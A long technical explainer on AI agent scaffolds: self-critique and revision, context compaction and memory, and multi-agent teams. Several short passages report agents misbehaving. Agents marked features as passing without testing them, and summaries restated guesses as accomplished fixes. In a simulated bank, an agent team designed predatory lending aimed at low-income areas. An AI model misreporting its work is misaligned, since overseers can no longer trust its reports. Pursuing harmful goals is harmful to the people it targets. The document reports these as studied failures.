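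Tests are less dependable, especially when the model writes them. Of the Python programs that passed Reflexion's self-written tests, 1.4% were wrong on HumanEval but 16.3% on MBPP, another set of short programming tasks. On MBPP, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1%.

Translating a task from ordinary language into a formal language can make revision productive. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models translated reasoning problems into logic programs, which a solver can run. Their average accuracy was 54.6% without revisions and 78.0% with them. Gemini 2.5 Pro needed fewer than one revision per problem on average, while DeepSeek V3 needed more than five.

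Advice from another model also counts as outside information, but it may be worse than what the first model already has. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 solutions to 500 arithmetic problems that Mistral, a weaker model, had worked out. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. Mistral's accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2% when it was given Llama's solutions.

### A pipeline for Olympiad proofs

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) requires complete proofs, which a scaffold cannot check by comparing final answers. In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) used the same model to write and grade the proofs, with no code, web search or other tools.

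1. The model writes a proof. Its instructions put rigour ahead of reaching an answer and tell it to admit when a proof is incomplete.
2. The model reviews and improves its draft.
3. In a separate call, the model grades the proof step by step without trying to repair it. Its report separates critical errors, such as false statements, from gaps in the justification.
4. An optional call reviews the report and removes mistaken complaints.
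5. The model revises the proof and sends it back to step 3.
6. The scaffold accepts a proof that passes the grader five times, and rejects one whose serious faults persist.

Requiring a proof to pass five checks is much stricter than requiring it to pass one. If the grader misses a particular flaw 30% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the flaw gets through all five checks only 0.2% of the time. A correct proof that passes each check 90% of the time would pass all five only 59% of the time, but rejection only sends it back for another revision. In practice, the mistakes may not be independent, since the same model may miss the same flaw every time.

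With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. The baseline came from MathArena, a group that tests models on mathematics competitions. In the baseline, each model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and chose the best one for human graders. Gemini scored 31.6%, Grok 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

All three models failed on Problem 6. Gemini's attempted proof that an easy upper bound was the best possible relied on a false claim about where tiles could lie.

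MathArena also ran the public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a later university competition. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%. This is stronger evidence than the Olympiad result because an independent group ran the test and the code was public before the competition.

Neither comparison separates the effect of better checking from that of additional computation. Gemini could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per call and almost always used them all on the first draft, so the second step gave it room to continue an unfinished proof. Huang and Yang also ran the whole procedure "some number of times" per Olympiad problem, which makes the amount of computation hard to compare. They judged the grader reliable from experience but did not measure its error rates.

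The pipeline still shows that a model can substantially improve difficult work without an outside check at the time of use. Conditions were also more favourable than in GPT-4's GSM8K test, because most first drafts were poor, which left more room for improvement and less risk that revision would make them worse.

### Is checking easier than solving?

Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes many trial divisions, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. Computer scientists have not proved that such a gap between solving and checking must exist in general. The P versus NP question is whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

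*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) applies the same idea to reasoning. A solver has to find a chain of deductions that leads to the conclusion, while a checker only has to confirm that each step is valid. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) observes that anyone with a checker can build a solver by testing candidates one after another, so the difference between solving and checking is the work of searching.

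Stechly and colleagues doubt that this reasoning applies to language models, which may rely on retrieving familiar patterns. Their colouring puzzle supports this doubt, because GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct colouring even though a short program can check one by examining each link in turn. The SAT results suggest that newer models benefit from easy checks much more often. Checking is easier for a language model only if the model can reliably carry out the steps involved.

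Some answers are hard to check by themselves. For example, there are 1,229 prime numbers below 10,000, and the obvious way to check that figure is to count again. Written working helps because a critic can examine the individual steps.

Checking facts from memory has a different weakness, because a model that has learned a false date may confirm it every time. Models may still find checking easier than answering, as people often recognise a name that they could not recall. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one study that found no such advantage when Qwen-2 answered factual questions, and another in which models were better at producing answers than at verifying them, but it does not conclude that the advantage is absent for facts in general.

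With essays and designs, a critic can only estimate quality. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting outputs with such a judge raises their expected quality but does not guarantee a correct result. Self-Refine's large gains on dialogue are consistent with this, since a reply can improve in many ways and has no single right answer that revision could replace with a wrong one.

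## Progress summaries and external memory

An agent can only check or revise work it can still read. Once the history of a long task outgrows the context window, the scaffold has to shorten it, move parts of it elsewhere, or start again with an empty window and a written record.

### Why long work outgrows the window

An agent that takes 200 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens of reasoning, tool calls and results, builds up a history of 400,000 tokens, which is too long for many models. Because the scaffold resends the earlier text at every step, the model processes about 40 million tokens in total. *ReFold* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in which only 7.8% of agent sessions ran long enough to trigger a summary, but those sessions used 44.2% of all tokens.

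A larger context window helps, but only up to a point. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, tested one model with windows of 32,000 and 327,000 tokens. The larger window raised its accuracy from 28.6% to 47.8% on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents. But Li, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *CompactionRL*, found little benefit from doubling GLM-4.5-Air's 80,000-token window. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 57.8% to 59.5%, a difference within the variation between runs.

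An agent's work can get worse well before its context window is full. Models often overlook information in the middle of a long text, and a history full of old search results and error messages contains little that matters for the next step.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces the earlier history with a summary, usually written by the same model.

1. The scaffold counts the tokens in the prompt until they reach a threshold.
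2. It then asks the model to summarise the goal, the work done so far, any unresolved errors and the next steps.
3. It builds a new prompt from the original instructions, the summary and, in many designs, the last few steps word for word.
4. The agent carries on from there until the prompt reaches the threshold again.

In the 200-step example, suppose the scaffold compacts at 100,000 tokens and each summary is 5,000 tokens long. The first compaction comes after 50 steps. Each summary leaves room for 95,000 new tokens, so the next compactions come when the agent has produced 195,000, 290,000 and 385,000 tokens in total. With these four compactions, the model processes about 10 million tokens instead of 40 million.

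If each compaction keeps a given fact 90% of the time, a fact from the first 50 steps survives four compactions with probability 0.9⁴, or 66%. If the final steps depend on ten such facts, the chance that all ten survive is 1.5%. This assumes the losses are independent, which is probably too pessimistic, because a model that kept a fact once as important is likely to keep it again. An agent can also recover many lost facts by reopening a file.

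A 5,000-token summary is also longer than many models produce. In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models summarise histories. When the input grew from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary grew only from 981 tokens (48% of the original) to 3,015 (3%). Asking for a very detailed summary barely changed its length.

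The models' summaries of the same history also differed across ten attempts, and both length and content generally varied more when the history was longer. Cim and colleagues address this by splitting the history into blocks and summarising each in a separate call, so that the number of blocks largely determines the summary's total length. They tested models of up to 120 billion parameters on question answering and dialogue, so frontier coding agents may behave differently.

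When Li and colleagues kept the working model fixed and changed only the model that wrote the summaries, the score on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 49.0% to 55.5%.

### Resets and written handoffs

A scaffold can also clear the context window completely and start a fresh agent, which reads a handoff describing the state of the work and the next steps. Anthropic used such resets because its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work prematurely as it neared its context limit, a behaviour the company calls "context anxiety". Resets fixed this when compaction had not done enough, but they used more tokens, added delay and made the scaffold more complicated. Anthropic dropped them with the newer Opus 4.5, in which the behaviour was largely absent.

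Much of the handoff can be files that the agent updates as it works. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) describes a design with two prompts, one for the first session and one for all later sessions. Two Anthropic engineers explain it in more detail in a talk, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026).

In the first session, an initialiser agent turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a feature list, a progress log, a start-up script and a Git repository, which stores every saved version of the code. The later sessions all start with an empty context window and follow the same routine.

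1. The agent finds its working folder and reads the progress log.
2. It runs the start-up script and a quick test to make sure the application still works.
3. It picks one feature that does not yet pass its tests.
4. It writes the code and tries the feature in a web browser.
5. If the feature works, the agent saves the code and marks the feature as passing.
6. If any features remain, the scaffold starts another session.

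An entry in the feature list might be "a user can send a message in a channel". It would include steps for testing this: open a channel, send a message, check that it appears, then reload the page and check that it is still there. The entry stays marked as failing until the agent has completed every step. Anthropic stored the list as JSON, a structured data format, because its models were less likely to overwrite a JSON file than an ordinary text document.

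This design relies much less on summaries because the code and its tests hold most of the state, and a new session can inspect them. But the feature list, like any plan written before the work begins, can be wrong. Wilson says that earlier versions could list hundreds of features and so commit later sessions to mistaken design decisions.

### Folding finished sub-tasks

Compaction happens whenever the context window fills up, so it can interrupt an agent in the middle of a line of reasoning. Context-Folding, a method Sun and colleagues published in October 2025, gives the model two extra tools and shortens the history at the end of each sub-task instead.

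- *Branch* opens a sub-task with its own instructions. The model can still see the main history while it works on the sub-task.
- *Return* ends the sub-task with a short message about the result. The scaffold then deletes all the steps in between and adds the message to the main history.

An agent looking for a bug could open a branch, search 30 files for the place where the program reads its settings, and return only the file name and line number. In one research task, four branches reduced a history of 107,000 tokens to 6,000.

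Models need training to use these tools well. When Sun and colleagues rewarded only the final result, the model left more work in the main history and completed fewer tasks within the limit. They therefore penalized work done outside a branch once the main history filled more than half the window. They also penalized failed tool calls and branches that a second model judged to have strayed beyond their assigned sub-task. The model still has to learn from the final reward to include what the agent will need later in the returned messages.

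The table shows results for Seed-OSS-36B, an open-weight model.

| Method | Window (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no extra training | 327,000 | 47.8% | 55.2% |
| Full history, trained | 327,000 | 54.0% | 57.4% |
| Compaction, trained | 32,000 | 52.7% | 55.0% |
| Folding, no extra training | 32,000 | 42.0% | 49.2% |
| Folding, trained on final result only | 32,000 | 56.7% | 56.4% |
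| Folding, trained with penalties | 32,000 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

After training, folding in a small window did clearly better than keeping the full history on research questions. On software problems the two methods were about equal, differing by only three tasks out of 500. The folding agent made almost twice as many tool calls on the research questions as the full-history agent, which may explain some of its lead. However, the compaction agent made nearly as many calls as the folding agent and scored 9.3 points lower.

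### Training models to summarise

CompactionRL, from July 2026, keeps ordinary compaction but trains the model to write summaries that help it complete tasks. The model works on a task, writes summaries when its context window fills up, and gets a reward at the end if it solved the task. Training applies this reward to the summary tokens as well as the work tokens. Nobody grades the summaries separately, because it is hard to say in advance which details the agent will need.

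A summary written early in a task affects the result only through the work that follows, and many later decisions also affect the result. CompactionRL therefore gives early summaries less credit. It multiplies the credit for each stretch of work by (γλ)ᴺ, where N is the number of tokens the model writes in later stretches and γλ is slightly less than 1. If training treated each stretch separately, it would assign credit as if the reward came immediately after that stretch.

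With compaction switched on, Li and colleagues' training raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 59.8% to 66.4% on SWE-bench Verified and from 21.3% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. A second version, which practised with compaction but did not learn from its summary tokens, scored 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified and 21.7% on Terminal-Bench. Most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified therefore came from practice at continuing from a summary, while nearly all the gain on Terminal-Bench came from better summaries. This split is approximate because scores varied by two or three points between runs.

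During training, the summaries became longer and more detailed, and the agent made fewer tool calls. This suggests that it spent less time rediscovering what it had already found. The method is now used to train GLM-5.2, a much larger open-weight model.

The final reward still gives little indication of which summary helped or which detail was missing. Jiang, Brbic and Moor (2026), in *RECAP*, use a more direct test: a good summary should lead the model to act as it would have with the full history. RECAP measures the difference between the model's probabilities for each next token in these two situations:

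D = Σ p ln(p / q)

Here p is the probability of a token given the summary, q is its probability given the full history, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Suppose the model has only two options, opening the right file or searching again, and with the full history it opens the file 90% of the time. If a summary lowers this to 85%, D is 0.01, and if it lowers it to 30%, D is 1.03.

RECAP sums D over the steps after a summary and penalizes the summary by the total. It also trains the model to act after a summary as it would with the full history. Both signals are added to the reward for solving the task. The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B, a small model.

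| Method | Window (tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no extra training | 128,000 | 49.2% | 49.8% |
| Compaction, no extra training | 32,000 | 40.7% | 45.8% |
| Compaction, trained on task reward only | 32,000 | 58.2% | 46.8% |
| Compaction, trained with RECAP | 32,000 | 62.8% | 51.1% |
| Full history, trained on task reward only | 128,000 | 63.8% | 55.5% |

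Without training, this model scored 8.5 points lower on research questions and 4.0 points lower on software problems when it used compaction in a small window. RECAP closed almost all of the gap between the trained agents on research questions and about half of it on software problems. On research questions, its summaries were 38% shorter than those of the model trained on task reward alone, so longer summaries are not always better, even though CompactionRL's summaries grew.

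The penalty on summaries did little by itself, and lowered accuracy on the research questions by 1.5 points. It worked only when combined with training on the later steps. RECAP's target is also imperfect, since a model that has trouble using long texts may act badly even with the full history. The reward for solving the task can correct some of this.

### The case against summarising

Semenov and Dorofeev (2026), in *Beyond Compaction*, raise four objections to summaries written by a model.

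- Nobody can predict what a summary will leave out, and the agent cannot tell from the summary alone.
- Prose loses the links between an observation, the decision based on it and the resulting action.
- The agent has to wait while the model writes. In Cim and colleagues' tests, compaction took up to 62% of the running time with a threshold of 16,000 tokens, and 9% to 15% with a threshold of 96,000.
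- The model may introduce false statements, which then replace the record that could have exposed them.

In Semenov and Dorofeev's alternative, the agent labels each stretch of work as exploration or action, and notes which exploration each action relied on. When the history exceeds its size limit, an ordinary program deletes the oldest finished actions first, because their effects remain in the files. It deletes exploration only after deleting every action that relied on it, and it never deletes the user's messages.

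In one test, an agent using GPT-5.4 attempted all 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 in a single session. The session used more than 80 million tokens, but the program managing the agent's history kept it near 80,000 tokens. The agent solved 68.25% of the tasks, compared with 68.40% when each task had its own session. This suggests that a very long session doesn't necessarily make an agent worse, but the test can't establish whether the program kept the right information, because no task required anything from earlier ones.

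A case study compared the new method with compaction on related tasks in three software projects. The new method cost 23% less. In the Linux kernel project, the agent that used compaction had to search again for details from its first task before it could complete the second. But both methods had trouble with the last kernel task, and the agent that used the new method got stuck in a loop until a person helped. Three projects with one run per method are too few to establish which method is more reliable.

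### Keeping the history recoverable

A scaffold can shorten what the model reads without deleting the original. ReFold, from October 2026, has the model add to each reply a one-line description of the step and the numbers of any recent steps whose output it no longer needs. The scaffold replaces those steps with their descriptions. If the agent reads the same text twice, the scaffold replaces the second copy with a pointer to the first. The model can bring back any removed text with a restore command.

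The scaffold makes these changes only once every three steps. Changing earlier text forces the server to reprocess everything after it, so constant small edits could add more processing than they save.

Su and colleagues tested ReFold with two models on five benchmarks, using 50 tasks from each. It cut token use by 18% to 60%, while the change in the number of tasks solved ranged from one fewer to three more. Combined with compaction in a 32,000-token window, it made 92% of compactions unnecessary.

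ReFold's results weaken the case against summaries. In one test, compaction permanently removed about a third of the text that tools had returned. Yet on the same benchmark, agents with compaction solved 37 or 38 of 50 tasks, depending on the window, and an agent with the full history solved 38. Most of the lost text evidently did not matter for these tasks. ReFold's clearest advantage is its lower cost, although recoverable text could be more valuable in longer projects.

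Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a service that saves every event in a permanent log outside the context window. The scaffold can retrieve any part of the log by position, such as the events just before an error, and shorten it before the model reads it. If the scaffold crashes, a new one can read the log and continue from the last event.

A recursive language model has more control over its search. The scaffold stores a long text as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to search the text or split it into pieces. The model can also call itself on a piece and use only the answer. With 400,000 tokens of history, the agent could search for every mention of a particular error and read only the surrounding lines.

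### How progress records fail

Storing the full history does not help if the agent never looks up a fact that its summary left out. Suppose a user says at the start that a program must run on an old version of Python, and the summary omits this. Every later file may use newer features and pass its tests on the agent's computer, and nothing in the prompt would lead the agent to check the history. Repeating the user's instructions word for word in every prompt prevents this error, but the agent can still lose facts it discovered itself.

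Summaries can also restate guesses as facts. "This change should fix the crash" may become "fixed the crash" in one summary, and the next will probably repeat it. Prabaker and Wilson warn that summaries can drift in this way even with newer models. They recommend a timestamped log of what the agent tried, which bug appeared, what it changed and whether the change worked.

Such a log also reduces the repeated work that made AutoGPT so unproductive. An agent that forgets a successful search usually loses only time. When Semenov and Dorofeev cut the history budget to about 50,000 tokens, accuracy did not measurably fall, but tasks took up to twice as long because the agent explored the same code again. Forgetting a failed attempt is worse, because the agent may repeat it indefinitely.

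*Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents*, a summary of Anthropic's post, also describes later sessions that saw the existing progress and wrongly declared the whole project finished. The feature list makes this mistake less likely, because the scaffold can keep starting sessions until every feature passes. But the agent marks the features itself, and it sometimes marked them as passing without testing them from start to finish. Later sessions then skip the broken features, because they choose their work from those still marked as failing.

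## Agent hierarchies and teams

A scaffold can run several agents at once, each with its own context window, and have them exchange results through messages, files or a database. A team can finish a large job sooner than one agent can, but it uses some of its computation for coordination and can lose information whenever one agent reports to another.

### Four arrangements

Suppose a user wants an analysis of a planned merger between two companies. A scaffold could organise a team in any of these ways:

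- Independent agents each do their own research without seeing the others' work, and the scaffold merges the results.
- An orchestrator divides the question into parts, such as regulation, company accounts and effects on operations, and assigns each part to a worker. The workers report to the orchestrator, which can ask for more before it writes the analysis.
- Peers each write an analysis, read one another's and revise their own over several rounds, until they agree or take a vote.
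- A mixture has an orchestrator but also allows workers to message each other directly.

A team of n agents that each make k model calls per round makes about r × n × k calls over r rounds, plus a few to direct the work or merge the results. Three agents making ten calls each per round need about 60 calls over two rounds, compared with ten for a single agent that works through the task once.

### What a team gains and what it pays

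A team saves time only on work that agents can do simultaneously. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence, n agents need

s + (1 − s) / n

of the time that one agent would take. With s = 10%, ten agents finish about five times as fast as one, and 1,000 agents just under ten times as fast. This rule, known as Amdahl's law, comes from the study of parallel computers. It is optimistic for agents because it leaves out the time they spend coordinating.

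Separate context windows let a team read far more than one agent could. If ten workers each read 100,000 tokens and return a 1,000-token report, the orchestrator reads 10,000 tokens instead of a million. But the orchestrator never sees what the reports leave out, and a worker may lack relevant information that another worker has found.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) includes a direct test of this weakness. Groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. An agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. With most models, groups chose correctly in only 17% to 36% of cases, although groups running Claude Mythos 5 managed about 85%.

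Agents can also check one another's work. A reviewer that starts with an empty context window is not committed to the argument it is reviewing. However, agents that run the same model often make the same choices. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents began a joint software project at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. Agents this similar will probably also share many mistakes and therefore miss them when reviewing each other's work.

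### Debate

Multi-agent debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, is the best-known way to organize agents as peers. Several copies of a model answer a question separately, then each reads the others' answers and writes a new one. After a few rounds, the scaffold takes the majority answer.

Debate takes more compute than voting because every agent has to read the other agents' answers in every round. It is worthwhile only if it beats a vote with the same number of responses, and it did not in Huang and colleagues' test on school mathematics. Smit and colleagues compared several debate designs in 2023 and also found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency and that its results depended heavily on the settings.

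One possible reason is that agents give too much weight to weaker team members. Infobae's *Los equipos de agentes de IA logran más resultados que uno solo* (2026) describes a study from Emory and Stanford universities in which teams performed worse than their most capable member, even when the researchers told them which member was the expert. The agents tended to compromise between the expert's opinion and everyone else's, and larger teams did this more.

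### The Google and MIT study

Most early comparisons gave teams more computation than single agents, or different prompts and tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) held these constant. Its 2026 revision covers 260 configurations. Nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic worked alone and in each of the four team arrangements on six benchmarks, except that one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks. The main experiments used at most four agents, and each system had an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, regardless of the number of agents.

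The table gives the average success rate of a single agent and the relative change with two kinds of team.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent agents | Orchestrator and workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (work of a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Workbench (office tasks with 16 tools) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
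| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft (making items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

These are relative changes, so +80.8% means success on the finance tasks rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. Peers did best on Workbench (+5.6%) and BrowseComp-Plus (+9.2%). Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%.

The finance tasks divide naturally, since one worker can read regulatory news while others study company filings and operations, and the orchestrator combines what they find. But making an item in PlanCraft takes a few steps that depend on each other. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split this work among three agents, one each for the recipe, the inventory and the crafting, although looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see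 the inventory.

Coordination also used up the fixed budget of 4,800 tokens. The next table divides that budget by the average number of turns, where a turn is one exchange of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | Turns per task | Tokens per turn | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 667 | 46.6% |
| Independent agents | 11.4 | 421 | 37.0% |
| Peers | 26.1 | 184 | 47.7% |
| Orchestrator and workers | 27.7 | 173 | 46.3% |
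| Mixture | 44.3 | 108 | 45.2% |

Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which the number of turns grows with the 1.7th power of the number of agents. It predicts 157 turns for a team of ten, which would leave about 30 tokens per turn.

The low score for independent agents is weak evidence about voting, because the scaffold in this study joined the agents' outputs without comparing them. A wrong result therefore went straight into the final answer.

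#### Two measures of error

Kim and colleagues report two figures for how much teams multiply errors, which differ by a factor of about ten. The task-level figure is the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. They put it at about 1.1 to 1.3, so where one agent fails on 50 tasks, a team fails on 55 to 65. The average success rates above imply slightly lower ratios, from 0.98 for peers to 1.18 for independent agents.

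The trace-level figure uses the tokens in the agents' logs to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause. It is 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for peers, 5.1 for mixtures and 4.4 for teams with an orchestrator. The 17.2 does not mean that independent agents get 17 times as many tasks wrong. They could not, because a single agent already fails on more than half of the tasks. Once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams, the figure had no significant effect on success.

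#### The 45% threshold

The study's best-known result is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. It comes from a formula fitted to all 260 configurations, in which the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 P

Here P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, or a success rate of about 45%. A strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

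The exact threshold is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, which could move the threshold a long way in either direction. The term for falling returns, 0.236 P, failed both of Kim and colleagues' stricter statistical checks, although they call falling returns their most robust finding. The term that passed both was the single agent's success rate on its own, which shows only that tasks that are easier for one agent are also easier for teams. The 45% rule did, however, match the results for 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

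The full formula fits modestly, with a cross-validated R² of 0.373, meaning that it explains about 37% of the variation among configurations left out of the fit. A simpler formula, using only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, reached 0.360. The full formula was better at ranking. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of the held-out configurations, compared with 20% for guessing, but those configurations came from the same six benchmarks used to fit it.

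SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench contributed only 20 tasks each, so a single configuration's score could be off by about 20 percentage points. Kim and colleagues also used the same prompts throughout, which made the comparison fair but may have disadvantaged arrangements that need their own instructions.

#### Strong and weak members

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. In all three model families, teams with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than teams with a strong orchestrator and weak workers.

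To save money, Anthropic now recommends the opposite, a strong orchestrator with cheaper workers. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, a Claude Fable 5 orchestrator with Sonnet 5 workers achieved 96% of the performance of Fable 5 alone on BrowseComp at 46% of the cost. Sonnet 5 is far more capable than the weak workers in Kim and colleagues' test, which included GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.0 Flash. A cheaper worker may be good enough if it can reliably handle its subtasks.

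### How teams fail

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published a catalogue of 14 ways multi-agent systems fail. The failures fall into three groups: faults in how the system specifies tasks and roles, misunderstandings between agents, and missing or inadequate verification. Kim and colleagues built on this catalogue to count errors in their own experiments.

| Type of error | One agent | Independent | Peers | Orchestrator |
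|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out known information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Failed coordination | None | None | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Mixtures had coordination failures in 12.4% of cases, probably because their communication rules were the most complicated. Adding an orchestrator cut omissions by about half or more, but teams with an orchestrator solved no more tasks on average than a single agent. The orchestrator's checking evidently caught real mistakes, but because the budget was fixed, it left fewer tokens for the work.

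Coordination becomes harder when agents have to change the same files. Anthropic told teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the share of proposed code changes that were merged into the main version fell steeply as teams grew. In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, but few were merged, often because they conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents avoided conflicts by rarely editing their teammates' files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes.

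Giving the teams fixed roles or a chief executive made little difference. All the games were bad, with incomprehensible interfaces and steep learning curves. Successful merging would not have fixed these problems.

Dividing the work can also leave no agent responsible for the whole. Infobae reports on a study by Anthropic and the research programme MATS in which a simulated bank wanted higher profits from new loans. A single agent refused to target the most profitable customers because it recognised this as predatory lending, but a team of agents designed a campaign aimed at people in low-income areas. The researchers attribute the difference to agents in the team focusing on narrow jobs and ignoring messages from colleagues who raised ethical concerns. The gap was much smaller with Claude Opus 4.5 than with two earlier models.

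### Anthropic's research system

In June 2025, Anthropic described the system behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent breaks a question into parts and creates subagents, which search the web in parallel and return condensed findings. Anthropic found that the system worked best on broad questions that agents could pursue in several independent directions.

t3n's *Das Claude-Kollektiv* reports that the team beat a single agent by more than 90% in Anthropic's internal tests, and that Anthropic attributed the gain mainly to the amount of computation. A single agent used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to LeMagIT's *Déployer un système multiagent ?*, while a team used up to 15 times as many. The team may therefore have had nearly four times the single agent's budget, so the 90% does not measure the benefit of teamwork alone.

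The lead agent also needed guidance on when a team was unnecessary. Anthropic's guidelines assign one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to a simple factual question, two to four subagents to a direct comparison, and more than ten to complex research. Anthropic considered the design less suitable for work in which every step depends on the others, as often happens in programming.

### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

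Some programming projects do divide well among agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes an early 2026 experiment in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code in the C language into processor instructions. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

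The team had no orchestrator, and the agents did not message each other. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and followed a simple routine.

1. The agent chooses a task and creates a small text file that claims it. If another agent has already claimed the task, the version-control system Git forces it to choose another.
2. It does the work, merges in the other agents' changes and uploads the result.
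3. It deletes the claim, and the scaffold starts a new session with an empty context window.

Carlini put most of the effort into the tests, because agents with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. While many separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's fixes, so the team was no faster than one agent.

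Carlini solved this by writing a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and the remaining files, chosen at random, with the new one. If the kernel failed, the fault had to involve the randomly chosen files, so each agent could look for bugs in different files. In Amdahl's law terms, the test made sequential work parallel, but it required a finished compiler to compare against.

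The model mattered too. Earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Even the final version generated less efficient code than GCC does with all optimisations switched off, and it relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. New features also often broke old ones.

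### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a version that a computer could verify from beginning to end, using the proof-checking language Lean. They wrote 13 million lines of code, and the final proof uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

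#### Why the first attempts failed

Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts started well, but that the agents soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University's DAPLab. The lab describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by Lean proofs (DAPLab, 2026).

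- A shared graph linked each statement to the smaller statements it depended on. Any agent could split a statement further or look up which unproved pieces were ready to work on, without having to remember the whole project.
- Statements and proofs were in separate files that Lean could check independently, so many agents could work without editing the same file.
- Each statement had a description in ordinary language, which helped agents find and reuse existing results.

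Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it cannot detect beforehand that a statement is false. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* explains that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it, which caught several false ones early. Agents also checked one another's plans. One had estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that its proof depended on a theorem by Ribet that was expected to take months. People occasionally suggested priorities, but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

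Anthropic credits the platform for the success, but the model may also have differed between the runs. Anthropic describes the model in the successful run as an internal research model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1, but does not name the model used in the failed attempts. The successful run also had a small head start, since about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate, came from the failed attempts.

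#### The second run

In November 2026, Anthropic reported repeating the job without Prove2Me. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin and colleagues (2026) gave 1,000 agents general-purpose tools, a shared database and a Git repository.

| | August run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Model | Comparable to Fable 5.1 | Early version of Fable 5.2 |
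| Coordination | Prove2Me | General database and Git |
| Human direction | Occasional | None during the run |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of Lean | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

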